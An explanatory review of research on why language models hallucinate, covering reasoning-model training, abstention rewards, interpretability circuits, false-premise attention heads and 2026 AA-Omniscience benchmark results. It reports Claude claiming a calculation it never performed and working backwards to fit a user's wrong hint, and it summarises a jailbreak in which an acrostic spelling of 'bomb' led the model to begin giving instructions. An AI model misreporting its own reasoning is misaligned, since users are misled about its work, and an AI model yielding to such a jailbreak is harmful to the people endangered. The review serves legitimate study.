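Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and programming, usually with binary rewards. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, reported that such training greatly increased hallucination. Their clearest comparison was between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same family. But Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared the same two models and found that R1 hallucinated less.

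| Test | Score | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval (Li and Ng) | Right choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA (Li and Ng) | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% |
| SimpleQA (Yao and colleagues) | Right answers | 23.8% | 28.5% |
| TriviaQA (Yao and colleagues) | Right answers | 76.8% | 79.0% |

The tests measure different abilities. SimpleQA and TriviaQA test factual recall, which a long chain of reasoning may improve. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Yao and colleagues reported only accuracy, so R1 could have given more wrong answers as well as more right ones if it abstained less.

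Some of Li and Ng's other results are hard to interpret. Small models that had learned to imitate R1's reasoning chose the right answer on HaluEval as little as 12% of the time, though choosing randomly between the two answers would give 50%. A score that low suggests a problem with following the task, not just missing knowledge. These models had learned by imitation alone, so reinforcement learning can't have directly caused their low scores. OpenAI's o1, by contrast, beat GPT-4o on all three of their tests.

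Yao and colleagues found that all four reasoning models trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning became more accurate on both tests, while those trained with only one of the two stages mostly got worse. In one model trained with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 45% to 16%. Such models often repeated the same faulty line of thought or gave a final answer that didn't match their reasoning, so failing to answer correctly doesn't always mean that a model lacks the fact.

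The evidence that these rewards discourage abstention is stronger. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics and then gave them problems that lacked necessary information or contained contradictions. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, the models gave that reply on at most 8% of these mathematics problems.

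Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. For Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, abstention on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems rose from 8% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary school problems fell from 90% to 85%. Abstention on unanswerable factual questions rose from 9% to 99%, but the experiment did not test any answerable factual questions, so the model may also have begun to refuse ones it could answer. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved on the unanswerable mathematics problems.

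Later reasoning models at least partly reversed the trend. OpenAI had reported that o3 hallucinated more than o1, but in the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, GPT-5-thinking-mini guessed far less than o4-mini, though OpenAI changed more than the reward between the two models. However, *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) still describes hallucination as worse in reasoning models and proposes penalizing individual steps that the evidence doesn't support.

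### Why long answers are harder

Suppose a model writes two biographies of a chemist. One has nine true claims and an invented prize, and the other has five true claims and no false ones. A rater who doesn't check the prize may prefer the longer biography. If each biography receives a single score, training then makes the invented prize more likely along with the nine true claims. If the rater notices the error and marks the biography down, training makes the nine true claims less likely along with the prize.

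Scoring each claim separately would avoid this. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for each true claim and took off 3 for each false one, so including a claim raised the expected score only if it was more than 60% likely to be true. But checking every claim against sources was too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs scores for many answers, so they trained another language model to predict the scores.

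This reward model can also lack facts. If its training examples include many true claims that are unfamiliar to it, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores, much as a chatbot trained on unfamiliar answers learns to guess. Kang and colleagues found this problem when the examples came from GPT-3.5, and reduced it by using answers from Llama 2 7B, the pretrained model they had turned into the reward model. Llama's answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

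| Share of claims that were true | Biographies | Plots of books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

The best version made at least as many true claims as the fine-tuned model, so it hadn't improved just by writing less. When it lacked details, it gave vaguer answers. Asked about the television show *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the best version wrote only that the show was a series of short films with puppets. Still, more than a third of the claims in the best version's biographies were false.

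Li and Ng scored each sentence of a model's reasoning against a supplied text. If a sentence contradicted the text, training made that sentence less likely, even when the final answer was right. Their version of Qwen 2.5 7B chose the right answer on HaluEval 83% of the time, up from 48% for the pretrained model. The method needs a text that covers the relevant facts, which trainers may not have for an obscure subject.

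Trainers can also apply the known-or-unknown test to each claim in an example answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to do this with a pretrained Qwen 3 model and 3,468 real training conversations. One existing method removed claims to which the model assigned a low probability. Their own method, Recall Rewrite, wrote five questions about each claim and sampled two answers per question. It kept a claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. If too little remained, it could replace the whole answer with a refusal.

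They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims are estimates from their percentages.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 |
| Improbable claims removed | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 |

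Removing the improbable claims cut unsupported claims by about a third, with almost no change in refusals or supported claims. This is some of the best evidence for Schulman's argument, because the model improved without learning to refuse. Recall Rewrite removed many more unsupported claims, but it also halved the supported ones. Some of its effect probably comes from the refusals in its training answers. Most of the new refusals were about people the ordinary fine-tuned model had hallucinated about. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the model also refused to write about some well-known ones.

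## Evidence from inside the network: telling ignorance from error

Recall Rewrite used a model's answers to infer which facts it had stored, but a model can store a fact and still answer wrongly. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity while the model answers. If pattern completion and guessing have different causes, that activity might differ even when the wrong answers look alike.

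### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

To compare the two kinds of hallucination, researchers need examples of each. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) collected them from three pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered each trivia question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. The researchers attributed the failure to ignorance if all six answers were wrong, counted the fact as known if all six were right, and set aside the remaining questions.

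They then asked about the known facts again, this time after text that might lead to a mistake. The mildest text was an instruction to be factual and precise. Another was a request for help with very hard questions, written in the voice of one of ten invented people. A third was a misspelt story about a test in which Alice, the cleverer student, asks the questions and Bob answers. The last was a set of three questions with wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H.

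A wrong answer at this stage counted as a hallucination despite knowledge, a category close to pattern completion. Llama 3.1, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be factual. The table gives the range across the three models, and its last column shows the share of these errors that disappeared when the researchers added an instruction to be factual and precise regardless of any problems in the text.

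| Text before the question | Errors on known facts, TriviaQA | Errors on known facts, Natural Questions | Errors corrected by the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to be factual | 4–5% | 8–12% | 17–34% |
| Request from an invented person | 4–6% | 9–13% | 21–35% |
| Alice and Bob | 4–6% | 9–14% | 17–28% |
| Three wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% | 9–51% |

The same instruction corrected only 1% to 3% of the errors that came from ignorance. Schulman's division predicts this, since wording can only bring out facts the model already has. This experiment is the closest anyone has come to testing the division directly.

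However, the contrast is partly a result of how the questions were selected. The ignorance group contained questions the model had failed six times, and the other group contained questions it had answered correctly six times, so almost any change of prompt should help the second group more. The added instruction was also nearly the same as the mildest text, which had preceded errors. It may have helped in the second group only because these answers are unstable and change with small differences in wording.

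Some of the errors may come from a change in the prompt format, because the model saw three worked examples before each question in the first round but only one in most of the later prompts. The test also leaves out facts that a model gets right some of the time, and many everyday errors probably involve such facts.

### Confident errors on known facts

If a model is unsure when it gets a known fact wrong, it could at least abstain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured how certain models were when they made such errors. The researchers tested seven models with up to 27 billion parameters, using the Alice and Bob story and a new text in which a child asks for help with a school project. This time they screened out answers that were right but worded differently, which removed 10% to 45% of the apparent hallucinations. The 2024 error rates may be somewhat too high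 because they relied on exact matches.

They measured certainty in three ways. The first was the probability of the answer's first token, and the second was the gap between that probability and the next highest. The third was semantic entropy, which groups several sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. For each measure, they found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using a sample with equal numbers of both.

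Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as confident under the cut-off. After the child's request, about 20% of the pretrained Mistral model's wrong answers began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% began with a token that had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that such tuning can damage calibration.

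Even a perfectly calibrated model normally makes some confident errors. In these experiments, certainty was higher overall for right answers, so it was still informative.

Confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. When certainty was measured by the first token, of the questions that produced a confident error after at least one of the two texts, 18% to 36% did so after both. For random sets of wrong answers of the same size, the overlap was 3% to 13%. Something about these questions, or about what the model had learned, led it to make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. A few of the questions may have had a second acceptable answer, which a filter for synonyms would miss.

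The story of Alice and Bob may also exaggerate the problem, because Bob is the weaker student and a confident wrong answer could be a good prediction of what he would write. But the child's request, which has no such character, also led to confident errors.

Making a model abstain whenever its certainty is low can't catch these errors. Simhi and colleagues tried three such methods, and all missed a substantial share. A stricter cut-off would catch more errors but would also withhold more right answers. These detectors are even weaker after a first error. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim.

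Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer an explanation for how a model can be confidently wrong. They treat a prompt as a collection of word groups, each of which makes some outputs more likely. The association between a group of words *s* in the prompt and a group *o* in the output is

Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [probability of *o* when the prompt contains *s* / probability of *o* in general].

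If a model mentions Elton John in 1% of its outputs overall, and in 20% of those where the prompt mentions *The Lion King*, then Ψ is ln 20, or about 3. Sun and colleagues gave the model OLMo 7B a text about a successful singer born in New York whose name began with "El". The right completion was Elvis Crespo. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to write Elton John, who composed songs for the film.

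In this account, a model hallucinates when the strongest association with a wrong output outweighs the strongest association with the right one. If the wrong association is much stronger, the model is confidently wrong. If both associations are close to zero, as with a very rare fact, the prompt makes neither answer more likely, and the output depends on which tokens are randomly sampled.

A dominant wrong association resembles pattern completion, and a lack of associations resembles guessing. The match isn't exact, because a model can have a strong wrong association without ever having learned the right answer. A model's certainty therefore can't distinguish ignorance from error without a separate test of what the model knows. The argument also assumes that word groups act independently, which they don't in real language. Sun and colleagues present this part as intuition, not proof.

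### What a model can reveal about its own knowledge

The simplest way to find out whether a model knows something is to ask it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was right. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they could answer it. Large models did fairly well at both, but the trained predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where their probabilities were less accurate. Schulman's hope that reinforcement learning could teach a model when to abstain rested on evidence of this kind.

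A model's written confidence estimate may not reflect everything its network has computed, so researchers also use probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is right, from the network's internal activity at one point in the text.

In the 2024 experiments, Simhi and colleagues trained probes to sort a model's answers into correct answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. They used up to 1,000 examples of each, training on 70% of them and testing on the rest. On TriviaQA, the probes were right 60% to 70% of the time after the three wrong answers and about 50% of the time after the other texts, compared with 33% for random guessing.

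The two kinds of error therefore look somewhat different inside the network, but a probe that is right half the time has little practical use. Even this accuracy may come partly from detecting how obscure a question's subject is, rather than whether the model has the fact. Questions that a model gets wrong six times are probably about more obscure subjects than questions it gets right six times.

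Another probe used the activity at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer. The model had the fact in every case, and the probe predicted with some success whether it would get the answer wrong, so the network already contained some warning of the error. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* and Nguyen and colleagues' work on abstention describe a similar gap between what a model detects and what it does. But a probe only shows that a researcher can extract the information. The network may have no mechanism that uses it, and the probe may have learned only which questions tend to cause errors.

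A probe's training data also matters. When Simhi and colleagues trained a probe on errors after the three wrong answers and tested it on errors after the story of Alice and Bob, it lost only about 5 percentage points on average. Most earlier work had trained probes on ready-made right and wrong answers, without regard to what the particular model knew. These probes always did worse at detecting errors on known facts, and they were useless for predicting those errors in advance. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann also found, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), that probes trained to recognise true statements did badly on negated ones.

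One model's errors are also a poor guide to another's. When two models were compared on TriviaQA, both could answer about 80% of the questions that at least one could answer. But when a misleading text was placed before the questions both could answer, both got wrong only 10% to 36% of those that at least one got wrong. A developer would therefore need to collect new examples and train a new probe for each model.

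### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers can test which signals a network uses by changing its internal activity and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers divided the model's activity into features, patterns that each tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another.

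"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a user asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that respond to well-known names become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress the default, so the model declines to answer.

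The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, and the model replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Suppressing the features that represent an unknown name or an inability to answer had the same effect. The model had no information about Batkin with or without these changes, so ignorance alone didn't cause the hallucination. The model made up an answer only when the changes suppressed its refusal.

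This can also happen without any intervention. If a model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person, the familiar name may suppress the refusal, and the model invents a plausible answer. A model might do this with the minor novelist from the invented cases, since one obituary could make the name familiar enough for the model to answer even if the model hasn't learned the month of birth.

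This circuit is a rough version of the rule Schulman wanted for when to say "I don't know". Its weakness is that it responds to whether the name is familiar rather than whether the model has the particular fact.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Javier Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) had found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some were active for films, cities, songs and sports players that the model could recall facts about, and others for ones it couldn't. Switching on the "unknown" features made the chat model refuse questions about famous subjects, while switching on the "known" features made it invent details about subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features also affected attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, including heads that normally carry facts about a subject to the end of the question.

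Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the pretrained model, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Pretraining seems to have created the familiarity signal, and fine-tuning connected it to "I don't know". This supports Schulman's idea that later training mostly teaches a model how to use what it has already stored.

It also helps determine whether an "I don't know" reflects a gap in the model's own knowledge or only imitates a person who finds the subject obscure. The features depend on what the model recognises, so its refusals are more than an imitation of human ignorance. But the signal is coarse. In the proposed experiment with invented people, every name would be familiar, so these features alone might lead a model to make up birthdays it had not learned. Made-up dates would therefore no longer be evidence for imitation.

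Both accounts cover simple questions about named subjects in a few models. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of the findings may be products of the tools. Researchers needed several hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Claude had also been trained not to hallucinate, and a model without such training may have no default refusal to suppress.

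### Following a hint and finishing a sentence

Anthropic's researchers also traced cases that look more like pattern completion. They asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. Claude wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one in the network. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, by contrast, they could see features for the intermediate step of computing the square root of 64.

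When the user gave a wrong answer to the hard problem as a hint, the model sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to it. This resembles accepting a false premise, but the model also lacked the right answer, so the case combines a gap in the model's ability with a tendency to follow the user.

In another experiment relevant to snowballing, a user got Claude to spell out "bomb" from the first letters of four other words and then asked how to make one. The model started to give instructions. Features that promote correct grammar and self-consistency kept the sentence going even after other features had detected that the model should refuse. It refused only in the next sentence, which began with "However".

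The mistake here was unsafe rather than false, but the same pressure could lead a model to finish a false explanation once it has started one. This pressure would also explain why *Self-Correction Bench* found that adding "Wait" or "However" after an error makes a correction more likely.

### Attention heads and false premises

In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a network that make it accept a false premise. They used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and kept only facts that the model gave correctly when asked directly. They changed one detail of each fact and built the false version into a question. For example, Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics, so they might ask why he won the 1920 prize. They counted an answer as right if it contained the true detail.

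On 4,004 such questions about films, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 24%, even though it had given all the underlying facts correctly, so ignorance can't easily explain its errors. The score may be slightly too low, because a model could object to a premise without supplying the right detail.

To measure how much each attention head contributed to the error, the researchers recorded the activity of all the heads on the original question and on a version with a meaningless placeholder, such as "XX", in place of the false detail. Then they ran the original question again with one head set to its activity from the placeholder version and all the others held at their original values. If this made the true detail more likely, that head had contributed to the error.

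A few heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had far more influence than the rest. They gave most weight to neighbouring words and little weight to the connection between the false detail and the subject of the question. Switching off five of them in the smaller model raised its score on the film questions from 47% to 78%, while switching off randomly chosen heads made no difference. In the larger model, switching off 15 raised the score from 24% to 59%. Yuan and colleagues had also identified heads using questions about prizes, and switching those off in the smaller model helped almost as much on the film questions, so the heads weren't specific to one subject.

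This is strong evidence that the model had the right answer and that part of its network interfered with it. The method is seriously limited as a repair, though, because it switches the heads off only at the words that contain the false detail, and somebody has to identify those words beforehand. Yuan and colleagues also tested it only on questions with false premises, so their results don't show how it would affect questions without them.

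They also reported that models were less certain when accepting a false premise, and suggested using this to detect such errors without outside knowledge. But calculating their best measure of uncertainty required knowing the right answer, because it treated right and wrong answers differently. The two measures that didn't require this were much less effective.

Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of ways to handle false premises included the method and also measured the effect on sound questions. The table gives the share of Syn-QA² questions on which each model earned full marks without documents. These are the questions with swapped names, such as the one about Anne Frank and Goethe.

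| Model | False premise, ordinary answer | False premise, heads off | Sound question, ordinary answer | Sound question, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66% | 69% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 57% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38% | 40% | 25% | 23% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 49% | 46% | 36% | 39% |

The method barely changed how the models handled false premises, and it made Llama 3 and Qwen noticeably worse at answering questions with sound premises. On the cancer questions, the share of false-premise answers that earned full marks changed by at most one percentage point for any model.

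The comparison is unfair to the method in one respect, because Wang and colleagues switched off the heads that Yuan and colleagues had reported for the film questions in Llama 2, and heads in the same positions in other models may not have the same function. Newer models may have different heads that interfere in the same way, but finding them would require repeating the search in each model.

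## Surveys of released models: how often they guess when they do not know

Outsiders can rarely examine the network inside a leading commercial model because the companies keep the weights private. But they can ask the model factual questions and count how often it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. In November 2025, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure this.

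### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or were already public, adds new ones, and corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong. This version has 3,000 private questions, according to Artificial Analysis's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Each model answers every question once, in its own words and without web search or other tools.

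An answer can be right, wrong or partly right, or the model can decline to give one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

This formula leaves out right answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right. It doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false, which is why "guessing rate" is a clearer name.

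The guessing rate can mislead when models differ in how much they know. Here are two invented models, neither of which gives partly right answers.

| Per 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 24 |
| Abstained | 20 | 56 |
| Guessing rate | 50% | 30% |
| Share of the answers given that were wrong | 25% | 55% |

Model B has a lower guessing rate than Model A but gives more wrong answers, because it fails 80 questions to Model A's 40 and so has twice as many chances to guess. More than half of the answers Model B gives are wrong.

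The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Model A learns ten of the facts it had abstained on. It now gets 70 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 10. Its guessing rate rises from 50% to 67%, although it makes no new mistakes.

AA-Omniscience therefore also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero. Model A scores 40 and Model B scores −4.

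### Results from autumn 2026

The table gives results on version 1.1 for five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The figures for the two Gemini models and the guessing rate for Claude Opus 5.5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The guessing rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

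| Model | Effort | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | 2% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | over 65% | 59% | under 21% | under 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 10% |

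The last two columns are calculated, as are the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and the guessing rate of Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48, so if it gets *r*% of the questions right and half of the rest wrong, then *r* − 0.5 × (100 − *r*) = 48, and *r* is about 65. The same method gives the guessing rate for Fable 5.1, which has a net score of 46. Artificial Analysis gives no accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra but reports that only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate, so GPT-6.2 Astra must be more accurate than Opus 5.5.

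These differences are too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 failed roughly 1,000 questions, so sampling error could move its guessing rate by about 3 percentage points either way. The margin for Argon is about 1 point.

Argon's rate depended heavily on the version of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had reported 15% on the older questions at the same effort setting. Faulty questions may explain part of the fall, because bad marking accounts for a larger share of recorded errors when a model rarely answers wrongly. But they can't explain all of it, because GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50% between the versions. Argon had the lowest rate among leading models on both.

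Companies' own figures are harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI then changed. A spokesperson said the company had made fixes so the post showed its best estimate of the model's performance. Within days, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model. The gap is too wide to plausibly be noise, so the two figures almost certainly measured different things. For example, a company might count false claims as a share of everything the model writes, which would give a much lower number than counting wrong answers as a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly.

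### Guessing as a trained habit

How often a model guesses depends on more than its ability. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 score 60 and 59 on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' combined measure of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. But Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not answer correctly, while Carbon did so for about one in nine.

Successive models from the same company provide a closer comparison. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed accuracies of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder reported in *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the newer model's guessing rate was 38 percentage points lower. Together, these figures imply about 16 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer per 100 questions. Google evidently got the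 newer model to abstain mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

OpenAI's models changed just as sharply, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had a guessing rate of 92% at max effort. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a rate of 51% and was 4 points more accurate. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 38 to 19, while abstentions and partly right answers together rose from about 3 to 18.

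OpenAI's rates haven't fallen steadily as its models improved, either. Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for GPT-5 in 2025, lower than that of the later GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same version of the test, the rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The latest rise may come partly from added knowledge, which can push the rate up as it did for Model A. But the rate has moved up and down by tens of points while general ability kept increasing, so it looks like the result of decisions made in training.

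These comparisons can't identify which decisions mattered, because developers change the data, the size of the network and the rewards between releases. Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, so their experiment is more direct evidence of its effect. The comparisons do show that commercial systems also differ greatly in how often they abstain.

Artificial Analysis has also given developers a reason to reduce guessing. In its Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and one minus the guessing rate counts for 5%. A model that cut its guessing rate from 50% to 10% with no change in accuracy would gain 2 points, which is more than the 1-point lead Opus 5.5 had over GPT-6 Astra when the current index launched. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025 offered no such gain.

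### Do cautious models withhold right answers?

A model could also have a low guessing rate because it abstains on questions it could have answered. In September 2026, the lowest rate listed in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that size can't store many specialist facts, so it presumably abstained on nearly every question, much as Llama 3 8B did when Zong and colleagues allowed it to.

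Argon's results are consistent with this explanation. It answered 50% of the older questions correctly, which Artificial Analysis noted was 5 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 points below GPT-6 Astra. Argon is newer and generally stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may well have been able to answer as many questions correctly but declined to answer some of them.

Per 100 questions, Carbon gave about 10 more right answers than Argon and 2 to 3 more wrong ones. If both models had learned the same facts, then by declining to answer more often, Argon lost about four right answers for every wrong one it avoided. That would benefit only users for whom a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good. But Google released Carbon a month after Argon and reported gains in other areas, so Carbon may have learned more facts.

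Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more right answers than Carbon per 100 questions, but also about 13 more wrong ones, so only a little over a third of its additional answers were right. We would expect roughly this result if the two models knew similar amounts and Opus 5.5 also guessed when it was unsure, although the models don't necessarily know the same facts.

The choice between such models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus 5.5 and Argon have nearly equal net scores, 48 and 46. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Argon would score about 42 and Opus 5.5 about 13. With no penalty, Opus 5.5 would lead by 17 points.

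Testers could measure how often a model abstains when it could have answered correctly by making it guess after each abstention, as Zong and colleagues did. If nearly all of Argon's forced guesses were wrong, its low rate would come from abstaining on the right questions, but it would be abstaining too readily if a third of them were right.

### Court filings and web search

Invented citations in court filings are the best-known examples of hallucination in ordinary use. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writes that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court sanctioned attorneys more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These numbers may be unreliable, because the same article reports a 4.2% hallucination rate for Carbon, while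 Artificial Analysis measured 11%. The tracker's count may also have grown because more lawyers use AI and more judges check for it. The cases show that hallucinations do harm, but a filing contains only the result, so it can't show which kind of hallucination occurred. The model may have lacked a suitable precedent and guessed. It may have been able to report that it knew of none, but continued the usual pattern of a brief instead. Or the lawyer may have asked for "the case that established" some rule that no court ever established, and the model accepted the premise. Telling these apart would require the lawyer's prompts and repeated tests of the same model.

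A lawyer who looked up each citation in a database would have caught the nonexistent cases, and a model with a search tool can do the same. It does not need to have learned the novelist's birth month if it can find the obituary and read the date there.

However, the model has to recognise when it needs to search, which takes much the same judgement as abstaining. Suppose that two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions from memory. Of the remaining 40, the bold model answers 20 wrongly and searches for the other 20, while the cautious model answers 5 wrongly and searches for 35. If a search finds the right answer 80% of the time, and the models abstain when it doesn't, the bold model ends with 76 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the cautious model with 88 right and 5 wrong. Jackson and colleagues also consider models that recognise gaps in their knowledge well suited to working with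 tools. A developer could avoid the problem by making the model search every time, but answers would be slower and more expensive.

As Artificial Analysis pointed out when it launched the test, a model that can search still needs knowledge to decide what to search for. If a programmer asks about an abbreviation and the model expands it wrongly, it will search for the wrong thing and may give a well-sourced answer to a different question. A false premise in the user's question can also misdirect a search.

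A model that is given documents can also make errors that a memory test doesn't detect, such as misreading a page or attributing a claim to the wrong source. Some newer tests check for these errors. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas. Graders compare each piece of work with the documents supplied for the task and give no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. A lawyer choosing a model would learn more from this test than from a guessing rate measured without documents.

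### What short factual questions leave out

AA-Omniscience consists of short questions, each with one accepted answer. A model that abstains when asked for a chemist's birthplace might still invent one when writing her biography, because a long answer gives it more freedom over which claims to make. The test also doesn't include conversations, where an early error could spread, and it isn't designed to measure how models handle false premises.

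Its questions are hard and specialised, so its rates don't apply directly to everyday use. A model with a 59% guessing rate may rarely hallucinate for someone who asks mainly about country capitals and famous films, because it will know most of the answers. The leading models were also tested at high or maximum effort, which costs more and takes longer than many users will accept.

Partly right answers count as failures but not as hallucinations. This is fair to a model that gives the right decade instead of an exact year, but it could also reward vague answers.

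The guessing rate counts every question that a model fails as one it didn't know. Models answer each AA-Omniscience question only once, so some of the recorded guesses may be pattern completion, like the errors on known facts that Simhi and colleagues collected. Paraphrasing the failed questions, as Kim and colleagues did, would help separate these errors from guesses, and would show whether Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra lacked the facts or only failed to retrieve them.
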